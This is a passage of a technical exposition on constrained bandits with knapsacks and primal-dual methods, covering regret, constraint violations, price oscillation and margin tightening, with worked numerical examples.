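A total regret of √T could come from small losses in every round or from large losses in a few. Sankararaman and Slivkins show that the optimistic algorithm rarely incurs large losses if the budget is a fixed share of T and much larger than K. The mean reward of its policy falls short of OPT/T by ε or more in at most about K·log T/ε² rounds, and this holds for every ε at once. With two arms, a million rounds and ε = 0.1, this bound is about 3,000 rounds, up to a constant factor. If each round serves a different user, nearly all users get a policy whose mean reward is about the best play's average per round.

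The same reasoning limits how often the policy's mean cost can exceed α by more than ε. The policy always meets the limit under the optimistic cost estimates, so its mean cost can exceed α by more than ε only in rounds where those estimates are off by more than ε. Such rounds are few because they occur only when the policy relies on arms that the learner has hardly tried.

Feng, Ma and Zhu (2026), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks*, study learners that aim for a good enough reward in each round instead of the highest total. For example, a cloud service operator may have promised to answer 95 percent of requests within 100 milliseconds, and exceeding that target may be of little use to customers. They set a threshold S and define satisficing regret as the expected sum over rounds of max(0, S − r(x_t)), where r(x_t) is the mean reward of the policy in round t. As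 with positive violation, rounds above the threshold do not offset rounds below it.

Satisficing regret can differ greatly from ordinary regret. In their example, an arm always earns 1 and costs 1, the budget is T/2 and the threshold is 1/4. A learner that alternates between this arm and the null arm earns T/2, the maximum possible, so its ordinary regret is zero. But its expected reward is 1/4 below the threshold in every second round, so its satisficing regret is T/8, or 1,250 over 10,000 rounds. A learner that chose between the two arms by tossing a fair coin in each round would have an expected reward of 1/2 per round, and therefore no satisficing regret, until the budget ran out, although it would still earn nothing in about half of the rounds.

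Running out early is a problem even for a learner that already knows a good policy. If the shop above repeated the best mix, it would miss about 25 of its 1,000 customers. With 100,000 customers and 20,000 jackets, it would miss about 250. Each missed customer counts as a full shortfall of S.

Feng and colleagues' method, SELECTwK, sets aside part of the budget, of order √T, to prevent this. It then works in stages:

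1. Run an existing algorithm for bandits with knapsacks for a while, with a proportional share of the remaining budget.
2. Average the policies it used and mix in a small amount of the null arm to lower the cost. The result is a candidate policy.
3. Play the candidate a set number of times to collect data.
4. Keep playing it as long as the pessimistic estimate of its mean reward is at least S and the pessimistic estimates of its mean costs are within the limit. If either test fails, start a new and longer stage.

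The averaging in step 2 matters because the existing algorithm may alternate between policies with high rewards that use a lot of the budget and policies with low rewards that use little of it. Their average can earn enough reward and stay within budget even if no single policy does both.

If the threshold is below OPT/T by some margin, the expected satisficing regret stays below a constant, however long the run. Under Sankararaman and Slivkins's result on individual rounds, the total shortfall could grow with log T. If the underlying algorithm has regret of order √T, Feng and colleagues' constant is about 1/margin², up to logarithms. It improves to about 1/margin if the algorithm also avoids large shortfalls in individual rounds, as they show existing methods for a finite number of arms do. If the threshold is out of reach, SELECTwK still keeps ordinary regret to about √T. Feng and colleagues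 observed both behaviours in simulations of a shop with limited stock.

All of this assumes that the budget grows in proportion to T. The reserve is also large in practice. For one resource, it is 10·√(T·ln(2T²)), or about 4,400 units over 10,000 rounds, which is more than twice a budget of 2,000. Over a million rounds with a budget of 200,000, the reserve is about 27 percent of the budget.

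## Algorithms that put a price on the budget

The optimistic algorithm solves a linear program in every round. A learner can avoid this by setting a price for each unit of a resource and adjusting the price until its use of the resource matches the budget. It then compares arms by their reward minus the price of the resources they use.

### From a linear program to a game

Let λ_i be the dual price of resource i, charged per unit. The Lagrangian of the linear program gives every mix x of arms a score:

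L(x, λ) = r(x) + Σ λ_i (α − c_i(x)).

The score is the mix's mean reward, minus a charge for use above the allowance α or plus a refund for use below it. If a mix stays within every limit, its lowest possible score is its mean reward r(x), reached when all prices are zero. If it breaks a limit, raising the price of that resource lowers the score without bound. The mix with the highest worst-case score is therefore the best mix that stays within every limit, which is the linear program's solution. By the duality theorem for linear programs, there are also prices at which no mix, even one that breaks a limit, scores higher than the program's maximum.

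Suppose α = 0.2, the mild drug A has mean reward 0.5 and no cost, and the harsh drug B has reward 1 and cost 1. At a price of λ, A scores 0.5 + 0.2λ and B scores 1 − 0.8λ. At λ = 0.5, both score 0.6, which is the average reward of the best mix of the two. This price equals the reward gained per extra unit of cost, since switching one round from A to B adds 0.5 to the reward and 1 to the cost.

At the right price, the learner has no reason to prefer either arm, so the price alone does not determine how often to play each one. Immorlica and colleagues solve this by treating the Lagrangian as a game. An arm player picks an arm a and a resource player picks a resource i, without seeing each other's choices. The arm player gains r(a) + 1 − c_i(a)/α, and the resource player loses the same amount.

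Picking a resource has the same effect as setting its price to 1/α and all other prices to zero. If the resource player picks it with probability q, its average price is q/α. Prices above 1/α are unnecessary, because at that price the whole budget is already worth T, and no policy can earn more than T. Time is one of the resources and every arm uses exactly α units of it per round, so picking time means charging nothing. For the two drugs and the null arm, the payoffs are:

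| Arm | Resource player picks harm | Resource player picks time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| B | −3 | 1 |
| Null arm | 1 | 0 |

In equilibrium, the arm player plays B with probability 0.2 and A otherwise, and its average payoff is 0.6 whichever resource the other player picks. If it played B more often, the resource player would do better by always picking harm, and if it played B less often, by always picking time. The resource player picks harm with probability 0.1, which makes the average price 0.5. Immorlica and colleagues prove that the arm player's equilibrium mix always solves the linear program and that the equilibrium payoff is always the program's maximum.

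### LagrangeBwK, round by round

The learner cannot compute the equilibrium because it doesn't know the means. Instead, LagrangeBwK, the algorithm that Immorlica and colleagues built on this game, has two learning algorithms play the game repeatedly. Its inputs are T, B and the two algorithms.

For the resource player, Immorlica and colleagues use an algorithm called Hedge. It keeps a weight for each resource, picks resources with probability proportional to their weights, and after each round shrinks the weights of resources that would have cost it more. For the arm player they use EXP3.P, which works in a similar way but has to estimate the payoffs of the arms it did not play. Each round goes as follows:

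1. The arm player picks an arm and the resource player picks a resource.
2. The learner plays the arm and observes the reward and the use of every resource.
3. The arm player receives a single number, the observed reward plus 1 minus the observed use of the picked resource divided by α.
4. The resource player learns what it would have paid for each resource, which the learner can calculate from what it observed.
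5. Both players update their weights. Play stops if the total use of some resource exceeds its budget or if the rounds have run out.

In the drug example, each play of B multiplies the weight of harm relative to time by e^(4η), where η is Hedge's learning rate, and each play of A multiplies it by e^(−η). The price therefore stays level when one play in five is B, which is the best mix of the two drugs. Hedge starts with equal weights, so the first price is 2.5, five times the equilibrium price. Many other algorithms start the price at zero and overspend while it rises.

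### Why two low-regret players find the best mix

The proof uses only the regret of the two players. Let v be the program's maximum, and let R₁ and R₂ be the regret of the arm player and the resource player after τ rounds. Leaving out random noise, the argument has three steps:

1. Whatever mix of resources the resource player has picked, some arm would have earned at least v per round against it. The arm player's total is therefore at least τv − R₁.
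2. The resource player has paid at most R₂ more than it would have paid by picking one resource i throughout. The arms played would therefore have earned at least τv − R₁ − R₂ against any single resource. This makes the average of the arm player's policies an approximate equilibrium mix, and so an approximate solution of the linear program.
3. Suppose play stops after round τ because resource i has run out. Against i, the payoffs add up to the total reward, plus τ, minus the total use of i divided by α. The total use is more than B, and B/α = T, so this sum is at most the total reward minus (T − τ).

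Together, steps 2 and 3 give a total reward of at least τv + (T − τ) − R₁ − R₂. Because v is at most 1, this is at least Tv − R₁ − R₂, so stopping early causes no further loss. If play continues to the end, time is the resource that runs out, and the same calculation applies.

The payoffs lie between 1 − T/B and 2, and the players' regret grows in proportion to this range. EXP3.P has regret of about √(KT) when payoffs differ by at most 1. With high probability, the regret of LagrangeBwK is therefore at most of order

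(T/B)·√(KT),

up to logarithmic factors. If the budget is a fixed share of T, this grows like √T, as the best possible bound does. For small budgets it is much worse. With two arms, 10,000 rounds and a best policy that earns 5,000, the formula gives about 700 for a budget of 2,000, compared with about 260 for the optimal bound in the previous section. For a budget of 100, it gives about 14,000, which is more than anyone could earn, while the optimal bound is about 800.

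The proof also gives no guarantee about the policy in any single round. The arm player's policies can keep moving around the equilibrium, with a mean cost above α in some rounds and below α in others, as long as their average is close to the equilibrium.

### Changing the arm player

The proof requires only a regret bound for the arm player, so a designer can replace EXP3.P with another algorithm that has one and keep everything else. Immorlica and colleagues call this the first "black-box reduction" from ordinary bandit problems to bandits with knapsacks.

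If the learner sees after each round what every arm would have done, Hedge can choose the arms too. This reduces the √K factor in the regret to about √(ln K), or from 32 to 2.6 for 1,000 arms. A news site that shows five headlines out of fifty has about 2.1 million possible sets. If it sees the clicks on each headline, it can use an arm player whose regret depends on the number of headlines, not the number of sets. Other arm players, including some based on regression, can take the customer into account.

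The replacement's payoffs depend on the resource player's choices, which change over time and respond to the replacement's own past choices, so the payoffs can change even if the arms' distributions never do. Its regret bound must hold with high probability under those conditions, so UCB1 can't simply be plugged in. A method that relies on a special pattern in the rewards works only if the payoffs, which include the charges for resources, have that pattern too.

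Because the arm player can handle changing payoffs, LagrangeBwK also works when an adversary chooses the rewards and resource consumption, although the learner can then guarantee only a fraction of the best reward.

### PrimalDualBwK: reward per priced cost

Badanidiyuru and colleagues had already used prices in PrimalDualBwK, an algorithm from their 2013 paper. It keeps a price for every resource, including time, and updates the prices multiplicatively, as Hedge updates its weights. In each round, it estimates each arm's reward and resource use optimistically, then plays the arm with the highest ratio of estimated reward to the total price of its estimated resource use.

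Suppose the learner already knows the two drugs' means, and a round and a unit of harm are each priced at 0.5. Drug A earns 0.5 and uses a round, so its ratio of reward to total price is 1. Drug B earns 1 and uses a round and a unit of harm, so its ratio is also 1. If the price of harm rises to 0.6, B's ratio falls to 0.91 and the learner plays A. If the price of harm falls to 0.4, B's ratio rises to 1.11 and the learner plays B. PrimalDualBwK thus mixes the drugs by switching between them as prices change, without drawing from a mixed policy.

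PrimalDualBwK matches the optimal regret bound from the previous section up to logarithmic factors, so its guarantee is far better than LagrangeBwK's when the budget is small. It is also fast, since its computation per round is proportional to the number of arms times the number of resources.

PrimalDualBwK is hard to adapt. Immorlica and colleagues point out that its two halves do not play a game against each other. Its rule for choosing arms needs all the prices and a confidence interval for every reward and cost, and those intervals make sense only if the means stay the same. LagrangeBwK's arm player needs only one number per round. Immorlica and colleagues also describe the analysis of PrimalDualBwK as very technical, while the proof for LagrangeBwK is short.

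### Constraints that are not budgets

LagrangeBwK relies on two properties of budgets. First, costs are never negative, so play can stop permanently once a resource runs out. Second, the null arm uses no resources, so its cost is below every limit by α, and the algorithm can therefore cap its prices at 1/α.

Other constraints may have neither property. An advertiser might require that it spend no more than the value of what it buys. The cost of a bid is then the spending minus the value, which is negative for a good bid. An advertiser that is over the limit doesn't have to stop, because later good bids can bring it back under.

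Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Celli (2024), in *No-Regret is not enough! Bandits with General Constraints through Adaptive Regret Minimization*, study constraints of this kind. They assume that some mixed policy stays below every limit by at least ρ, the Slater slack. At a price of 1/ρ, this policy earns a refund of 1 per round, as much as the largest possible reward, so higher prices are unnecessary. But the learner may not know ρ. It can estimate ρ from some early rounds in a stochastic environment, but in an adversarial one, early rounds may predict later ones poorly.

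Even with a suitable cap on the price, low regret may not prevent large violations. In one of their examples, the learner can play X, Y or the null arm. The table fills in the numbers for 9,000 rounds, a limit of 0.2 and a maximum price of 5:

| Rounds | Reward of X | Reward of Y | Cost of either | Arm played | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | X | 0 |
| 3,001–6,000 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | Y | 0 |
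| 6,001–9,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | Y | 5 |

The arm player earns 6,000 in the first 6,000 rounds. Over the next 3,000 rounds it pays 5 × 0.2 = 1 per round for exceeding the limit, which leaves it with 3,000. The null arm would also have earned 3,000, with nothing in the first 6,000 rounds and then a refund of 1 per round. Playing only X or only Y would have earned zero. The arm player therefore has no regret. The price player also has none, because the price makes no difference while costs equal the limit, and the maximum price is the best choice after that.

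The learner nevertheless ends up 600 units over the limit, and the excess grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The arm player did well enough early on to keep playing a bad arm for 3,000 rounds with no overall regret. A hard budget of 1,800 would have ended play at about round 7,500, with no loss of reward. The example also depends on rewards and costs that change over time. In a stochastic environment, the two players face the same game on average in every round, and ordinary low regret is enough.

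### Low regret on every interval

To fix this, Bernasconi and colleagues require both players to be weakly adaptive, meaning their regret must grow more slowly than T on every interval of rounds, not just over the whole run. In the example, the arm player loses 3,000 in the last 3,000 rounds while the null arm would have earned 3,000, so its regret on that interval is 6,000, or two thirds of T. A weakly adaptive player could not behave this way in long runs.

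For the prices, Bernasconi and colleagues use online gradient descent, which changes each price after every round to

max(0, λ + η·(cost − limit)),

where η is a small step size. They set no maximum price, so the learner doesn't need to know ρ. For the arm player they use EXP3-SIX, a relative of EXP3.P with low regret on every interval.

They prove that the prices then limit themselves, with a sum that stays below 13m/ρ with high probability. If the sum rose from 2/ρ to 12m/ρ, the rise would take many rounds because the steps are small. During those rounds, the policy with slack ρ would have earned a refund of at least 2 per round. The arm player would have averaged less than 1, because rising prices mean that its charges exceeded its refunds. Its regret over the interval would then be at least the number of rounds in it, which the interval guarantee rules out.

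Bounding the price also bounds the violation, because each round adds at least η times the excess cost to the price. The signed violation is therefore at most the price divided by η. With K arms, this violation is at most of order (m²/ρ)·√(KT), up to logarithmic factors, and a similar bound holds for the running total after every round. In a stochastic environment, the regret is at most of order (m²/ρ²)·√(KT). The extra factor of 1/ρ appears because EXP3-SIX's regret grows with the square of the payoff range.

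The constants in the proof are very large. With one constraint and a slack of 0.2, the bound on the violation falls below T only after more than a trillion rounds. The result shows how violations grow in the long run but gives no useful bound for a run of ordinary length.

### Budgets that refill

Kumar and Kleinberg proposed a version of bandits with knapsacks in which an arm's resource consumption can be negative, meaning that playing it refills the resource, as when a shopkeeper spends a day fetching stock instead of selling. *Bandits with Replenishable Knapsacks* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2023) gives a primal-dual algorithm for this version. It replaces the null arm with one that restores at least β units of every resource per round (on average, if the environment is stochastic).

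Each round can use at most one unit of each resource. If less than one unit of any resource is left, the learner plays the refill arm and neither player updates. Otherwise, the two players choose an arm and prices as usual. This rule keeps every stock from falling below zero, and running out of a resource pauses normal play instead of ending it.

The price player needs low regret on intervals because of the pauses. Up to the last time stock runs short, the arm player has been spending too much, so a high price would have been best. After that, stock is sufficient and the best price is zero. A price player that does as well as the best single price over the whole run may do badly in both parts. An ordinary arm player is good enough if the learner knows β, but otherwise the arm player must be weakly adaptive as well.

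In a stochastic environment, Bernasconi and colleagues obtain regret of order √(KT), multiplied by m⁴/(α + β)² if β is unknown. Kumar and Kleinberg's bound grows only logarithmically with T, but it also grows with 1/Δ², where Δ is again a measure of the best choice's lead. If Δ is 0.01, 1/Δ² is 10,000. The √(KT) bound doesn't depend on Δ, so it is more useful when the choices are close.

*Online Resource Allocation with Replenishable Budgets* (Chiefari, Stradi and Marchesi, September 2026) studies an easier problem, in which the learner sees the reward and cost of every action before it chooses. A cloud provider, for example, may know what a task pays and how much memory it needs, but not which tasks will arrive later. Because the learner doesn't have to explore, the algorithm needs no arm player. It picks the action with the highest reward minus charges, then updates the prices by gradient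 descent.

Refills complicate pricing in two ways. An action that uses 0.8 units of a scarce resource and restores 0.8 units of another has a net charge of zero if both have the same price, so it can look harmless. Playing the refill arm would also lower prices, and the learner would overspend again as soon as the stock recovered. Chiefari and colleagues therefore leave prices unchanged whenever a shortage forces a refill. They prove that the sum of the prices never exceeds 4√m/(α + β), even though charges for different resources can partly cancel.

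If the learner knows the refill rate β, its expected regret in a stochastic environment is at most (2 + 12m√T)/(α + β). With one resource, α = 0.2 and a million rounds, this bound is about 60,000 without refills. If the refill arm restores at least 0.2 units per round, the bound falls to about 30,000, or to about 37,500 if the learner doesn't know the refill rate.

The algorithm never exceeds the total budget. It can still exceed a running budget, because all prices start at zero and the learner at first takes the action with the highest reward, however much of the budget that action uses.

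## Why a total budget allows heavy violations early on

A learner with a total budget can do much of its harm in the early rounds, for three reasons. The budget limits only the final sum, so it doesn't restrict when the harm occurs. An algorithm that penalizes resource use often starts with a penalty of zero and raises it only after the learner has used too much. And if researchers measure violations by their signed sum, later rounds below the limit offset earlier violations.

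The earlier example of two drugs illustrates this. Drug A has reward 0.5 and no cost, drug B has reward 1 and cost 1, α is 0.2, and there are 10,000 patients.

### Any order meets the budget

The linear program for the best mix sets each arm's share of the rounds but not the order of play, so any schedule with 2,000 plays of B and 8,000 of A is optimal. Chen and colleagues describe the best policy for these two arms under a total budget as playing B for the first αT rounds and then switching to A.

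If the trial runs to the end, all these schedules give the harsh drug to the same number of patients. But if the sponsor stops the trial after 2,000 patients, a learner that started with B has given B to all 2,000, while a learner that played one B after every four As has given B to 400. The first learner never gets to give the 8,000 safe treatments that would have brought its average down.

A learner may also have a reason to spend early, because what it learns about an arm at the start is useful in more rounds. Liu and colleagues note that a limit on the whole run leaves the learner nearly as free in the early rounds as it would be with no limit. A designer can prevent heavy early spending with a spending schedule, but that is an additional constraint.

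### The price rises only after overspending

Many primal-dual algorithms adjust the price after every round by the gradient descent rule from the previous section,

λ ← max(0, λ + η(cost − α)).

*AFA-BANDIT* (2026), for example, uses such a rule, with a cap on the price, to decide which information to acquire before classifying each case.

Suppose the learner already knows both drugs' means, so it doesn't need to explore. In each round it plays the arm with the highest value of reward minus λ times cost, where λ is the current price. A scores 0.5 at any price and B scores 1 − λ, so the learner plays B until the price reaches 0.5. With η = 0.01, each play of B raises the price by 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. The price is 0.496 after 62 plays and 0.504 after 63, so the first 63 patients all get the harsh drug. A learner that solved the linear program with the same knowledge would have used the best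 mix from the first patient on.

As the previous section showed, this rule keeps the signed violation at or below λ/η. If the price starts at zero and then stays above it, every round adds exactly η(cost − α) to the price, so the bound becomes an equality:

cumulative overspending = λ/η.

To reach a price of 0.5, the learner has to overspend by 0.5/0.01 = 50 units, whichever arms it uses to do so.

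The learner never makes up for these 50 units. After the first 63 rounds, it settles into a cycle of four As and one B, which keeps the price between 0.498 and 0.506. By the same formula, the signed violation stays between 49.8 and 50.6. At the end of the trial, the learner has played B 2,050 times instead of 2,000. A hard budget would have run out in about round 9,750.

A different starting price changes the overspending to (λ − starting price)/η. If the price started at 2.5, as it does for these drugs in LagrangeBwK, this learner would give the first 1,000 patients the mild drug and underspend by 200 units. It would play B about 1,800 times and earn 5,900 instead of 6,000. Only a starting price of 0.5 avoids both overspending and underspending, and calculating that price requires the means.

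Some algorithms track overspending directly. Liu and colleagues record it in a "queue" that starts at zero, and divide the queue by a factor that grows with √t to get the price. Because this factor grows, the queue must also grow to hold the price steady, so they add a safety margin that lengthens the queue without actual overspending. *Online Convex Optimization with Time-Varying Constraints* (2017) proves more generally that the average violation is at most the final queue divided by the number of rounds, plus terms that stay small if the decisions change slowly. *Non-stationary Bandits with Knapsacks* (2022) applies the same method to budgets in a changing environment and shows that the expected overspending on each resource is at most of order √T.

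### Faster and slower prices

A larger step size η shortens the delay but makes the price less stable. For the two drugs, the results over 10,000 rounds are:

| η | Plays of B before the first A | Total plays of B | Final overspending | Range of the price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2,001 | 1 | 0.4 to 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 2,005 | 5 | 0.48 to 0.56 |
| 0.01 | 63 | 2,050 | 50 | 0.498 to 0.506 |
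| 0.001 | 625 | 2,500 | 500 | 0.4998 to 0.5006 |

The largest step looks best here because each drug's cost is fixed and the learner has only two arms to tell apart. Large steps do more harm when costs are random. Take again the arms P (mean reward 0.5, mean cost 0.4) and Q (0.6 for both), along with the null arm, and suppose that every play of P or Q costs either 0 or 1. The right price is 1.25, at which the learner plays P about half the time and the null arm otherwise. Q is the best choice only at prices below 0.5.

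With η = 0.01, the learner overspends by about 125 units while the price rises, but it plays Q only in roughly the first 125 rounds. With η = 1, it never overspends by more than 2 units, but a few plays in a row that use none of the budget are enough to push the price below 0.5. The learner therefore plays Q in about 460 of the 10,000 rounds and earns about 75 less than the best policy's 2,500.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same trade-off for large neural networks: violations occur if the price reacts too slowly, and the policy becomes overcautious if it reacts too strongly. Proofs usually require a step of order 1/√T, which is 0.01 for 10,000 rounds. With that step, the formula above gives overspending of order √T. A step of 1/√t starts large and shrinks. It would raise the price past 0.5 after a single play of B, but the price would be most erratic at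 the start, when the learner usually knows least.

### Why the price and the policy oscillate

The learner in the first example never chooses a mix of the drugs, because at any price other than 0.5 it strictly prefers one of them. Its policy's mean cost is therefore 0 or 1 in every round, and equals 0.2 only when averaged over five rounds.

Other algorithms change their policy gradually, which can produce longer swings. Suppose the learner starts by choosing each drug with probability 1/2. After every round, it multiplies the odds of B by e^(η(0.5 − λ)), and the price λ changes by η × (the policy's mean cost − 0.2). With η = 0.01 for both updates and a starting price of zero, the probability of B first climbs to about 59 percent. It then cycles between about 5.5 and 44 percent, with each cycle taking roughly 1,650 rounds.

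The swings persist because the price and the policy are never right at the same time. The probability of B keeps rising while the price is below 0.5, so it peaks at 44 percent when the price reaches 0.5. The learner is still overspending then, so the price keeps rising to about 1. By that point the probability of B has fallen to the right level, 20 percent, but the high price keeps pushing it down.

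In each cycle, the price rises from 0 to 1 and falls back. The learner therefore overspends by 1/0.01 = 100 units and then underspends by the same amount. Its signed violation never exceeds about 130, but its positive violation grows by 100 every cycle, reaching about 600 after 10,000 rounds and 60,000 after a million. Halving both step sizes makes the cycles twice as long but leaves the swings in the probability just as wide.

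Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain such swings with control theory. The usual price update is a form of integral control, which corrects for the sum of past errors but does not respond separately to the current error or to how it is changing. When they trained simulated robots with this update, the cost and the price oscillated throughout training, with the price a quarter of a cycle behind. Adding terms that respond to the current excess and to how fast the cost is changing damped the swings and greatly reduced violations. They also note that earlier convergence proofs require the price to change more slowly than the policy, so a learner may go through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

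*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) attributes the oscillation to the same lag and adds an estimate of disturbances so that the penalty weight responds to them in time. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the cycle of weak penalties and overshooting gets worse when a neural network sets a separate penalty weight for each state.

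### A good average can hide a bad policy

Guarantees for primal-dual algorithms often cover only the average of the learner's policies, as LagrangeBwK's does. In the example with gradual updates, that average is close to the best mix, but the learner hardly ever plays the best mix. A hospital that adopted the learner's latest policy when the trial ended could give the harsh drug to anywhere from 5.5 to 44 percent of patients.

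Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, show this in an experiment with two arms, where the best policy plays one arm 30 percent of the time and the other 70 percent. Over 1,000 updates, a standard primal-dual method keeps oscillating around that mix. Using the average policy instead would require storing all 1,000 policies and drawing one at random. The guarantee covers only the average over the draw, so the drawn policy may still be far over the limit. Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, make the same objection for robots, which run on a single final policy.

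Both groups damp the oscillation with regularization. They add a bonus for randomness to the learner's objective, which keeps the policy from swinging to extremes, and a term that pulls the penalty rate for overspending towards zero, which weakens the influence of old overspending. The learner then converges to the solution of a slightly altered problem, so the added terms have to be small.

### Research on error cancellation

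Much of this research uses constrained Markov decision processes, in which the learner takes a series of actions and each action can change the situation it faces next. Each complete series is an episode, and the limit applies to the policy's expected total cost per episode. A constrained bandit problem is the special case with one action per episode and a situation that never changes. Below, T is the number of episodes.

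In *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) compared two kinds of algorithm. For algorithms that solve an optimistic linear program in every episode, they proved that the positive violation grows no faster than about √T. For algorithms that use Lagrange multipliers, which need less computation, they could prove this only for the signed violation, which permits "cancellation of errors". They did not think a cleverer proof would remove the difference, because it comes from the known convergence guarantees for the underlying optimization method. They left open whether any algorithm of the second kind could do better.

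Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, point out that regret and signed violation can both cancel across episodes, so both could be zero even if every second episode is unsafe. In their example, a drone crashes into a wall, and flying very cautiously in the next episode doesn't help.

They then tested whether this happens in practice, using a randomly generated problem in which high-reward actions tended to be unsafe. The standard primal-dual algorithm kept breaking the limit throughout the run. It had better signed scores than their regularized version but worse positive scores. As in the example with gradual updates, a larger step made the oscillation faster but no smaller, and only regularization reduced its size.

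Müller and colleagues also answered the open question by proving that their algorithm's positive violation grows no faster than about T^0.93. This guarantee is weak because, leaving out constants, the average violation per episode it permits falls below 0.1 only after about 200 trillion episodes. The algorithm did much better in their simulations than the bound suggests, but they chose its settings by experiment instead of using the ones in the proof.

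Later work improved the rates. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) gives a primal-dual method whose regret grows only as √T, even when good rounds can't offset bad ones. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, point out that such √T methods have guarantees for the average policy but not for the final one. Their algorithm combines regularization with a shrinking safety margin. It keeps the positive violation nearly constant and converges to a good final policy, but its regret bound is higher, at about T^(5/6).

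### Is overspending of order √T negligible?

When the cost is money, this overspending hardly matters over a long run. In the first example, 50 extra units over 10,000 rounds come to 0.005 per round. With a million rounds and η = 0.001, the excess is 500 units, or 0.0005 per round. Random overspending under the best mix is of a similar size.

This argument is less convincing if the cost is harm to patients, because nearly all the overspending comes at the start. After 1,000 rounds the average cost is still 0.25, and the learner is over the running budget in all 10,000 rounds. A longer trial also starts with more harsh treatments. With a million patients, the first 625 all get the harsh drug. Still, the delay in the price adds only 50 harsh treatments to the 2,000 that the budget permits. Anyone who objects to the first 63 harsh treatments because they harm patients should also object to the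 other 1,987.

The reply also depends on whether the positive or the signed violation is of order √T. Müller and colleagues show that if the positive violation is, large excesses must become rare. At most √T/ε episodes, up to constants and logarithms, can be over the limit by ε or more. For ε = 0.1, that is 10 percent of 10,000 episodes but only 1 percent of a million. A bound on the signed violation does not imply that large excesses become rare. The learner with gradual updates keeps its signed violation below about 130, yet its policy is over the limit by at least 0.1 in almost 30 percent of rounds, however long it runs.

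Zuo and colleagues reject averaging violations over rounds for some harms. They cite automated anaesthesia, where a few severe violations may do irreversible damage, and power grids, where every violation adds to the wear on equipment. Even a small violation may be too much in such cases. But to avoid every violation, the learner must know a safe starting point in advance.

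## Tightening the limit to cancel the overspending

In the previous section's trial, a learner with step size η = 0.01 ended 50 units over budget because its price had to rise from zero to 0.5. One remedy is to run the same algorithm with a stricter limit, α − ε, where ε is a small margin. Once the price has settled, the learner spends about ε less per round than the true limit allows, which gradually offsets the early excess.

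The learner still overspends the stricter limit by about 50 units, for the same reason as before. With a margin of ε, it has overspent the true limit of 0.2 by about 50 − εt units after t rounds. This overspending reaches zero at round 10,000 with a margin of 0.005, and at round 1,000 with a margin of 0.05. The table shows the results over 10,000 rounds, including those for a margin that shrinks over time.

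| Target | Plays of B before the first A | Back within budget | Total plays of B | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 63 | never | 2,050 | 6,025 |
| 0.195 | 63 | about round 10,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| 0.15 | 59 | about round 1,000 | 1,550 | 5,775 |
| 0.2 − 0.8/√t | 50 | about round 1,000 | 1,890 | 5,945 |

Aiming at 0.195 lowers reward by 25, which the first learner had earned only by overspending. Aiming at 0.15 lowers it by 250, because the learner keeps spending below the limit long after it has offset the excess. The shrinking margin offsets the excess just as quickly and lowers reward by about 80. Over a million rounds, the fixed margin of 0.05 would lower reward by about 25,000 and the shrinking one by about 800.

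None of these margins does much to protect the first patients. A stricter limit makes each play of B raise the price slightly more, but the price still starts at zero, so at least the first 50 patients all get the harsh drug. Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values*, measures the largest overspend over any stretch of consecutive rounds, which later savings cannot reduce. For the learner that aims at 0.195, the final signed violation is zero, but this measure is still about 50. It equals the size of the reserve needed to cover the overspending, where the reserve starts full and savings can refill it, like a battery or credit line.

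### Why tightening needs slack

A learner can aim below the limit by a given margin only if some policy can stay below it by that much. The margin therefore can't exceed the Slater slack ρ, the most by which a single mixed policy can stay below every limit at once. ρ is at least α if there is a null arm, but can be much smaller, or zero, otherwise.

Suppose a good arm has reward 1 and a mean cost of 0.2, exactly the limit. If the learner can also skip rounds, the slack is 0.2. To lower its average cost to 0.195, it has to skip 2.5 percent of rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, this saves 50 units of cost and loses 250 in reward. If the only alternative is a useless arm with a mean cost of 0.19, the slack is 0.01. The learner then has to play the useless arm half the time to save the same 50 units, and it loses 5,000 in reward. If the useless arm also had a mean cost of 0.2, the learner could never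 cancel any overspending.

Liu and colleagues prove the general version by replacing a share ε/ρ of the best policy with the policy that has slack ρ. The mix costs at most α − ε on average. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, it earns at most ε/ρ less per round than the best policy. The actual loss can be much smaller. For the two drugs, a margin of 0.05 gives a bound of 0.25 per round, but the loss is only 0.025 because the mild drug also cures patients.

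A learner that must keep its violation very low cannot avoid the factor 1/ρ in its regret. In *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025) construct two problems with one constraint each. If an algorithm's positive violation grows more slowly than √T on the first problem, its regret on the second must be at least of order √T/ρ.

Suppose each play of the good arm above costs either 0 or 1. Even after 10,000 plays, the average cost is uncertain by about 0.004, so the learner can't reliably tell a mean of 0.2 from one of 0.204. If the mean is 0.204, playing the arm in every round overspends by 40 units. To rule that out, the learner has to skip about 2 percent of rounds, which wastes about 200 in reward if the mean is really 0.2. With a slack of only 0.02, the learner has to use the alternative in about 17 percent of rounds and may waste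 about 1,700.

### The pessimistic-optimistic algorithm

Liu and colleagues' queue algorithm, mentioned in the previous section, uses a shrinking margin. In each round, a case arrives, such as a patient with a known age and medical history. The learner sees what every arm would cost for this case before it chooses, but it has to learn the rewards, which are a linear function of d features. With one constraint, a round goes as follows:

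1. Set the margin to ε_t = √(6/t) and the scaling factor to V_t = ρ√(2t/3).
2. Estimate each arm's reward optimistically.
3. Play the arm with the highest value of estimated reward − (Q/V_t) × cost, where Q is a queue that starts at zero.
4. Update the queue to max(0, Q + cost − α + ε_t).

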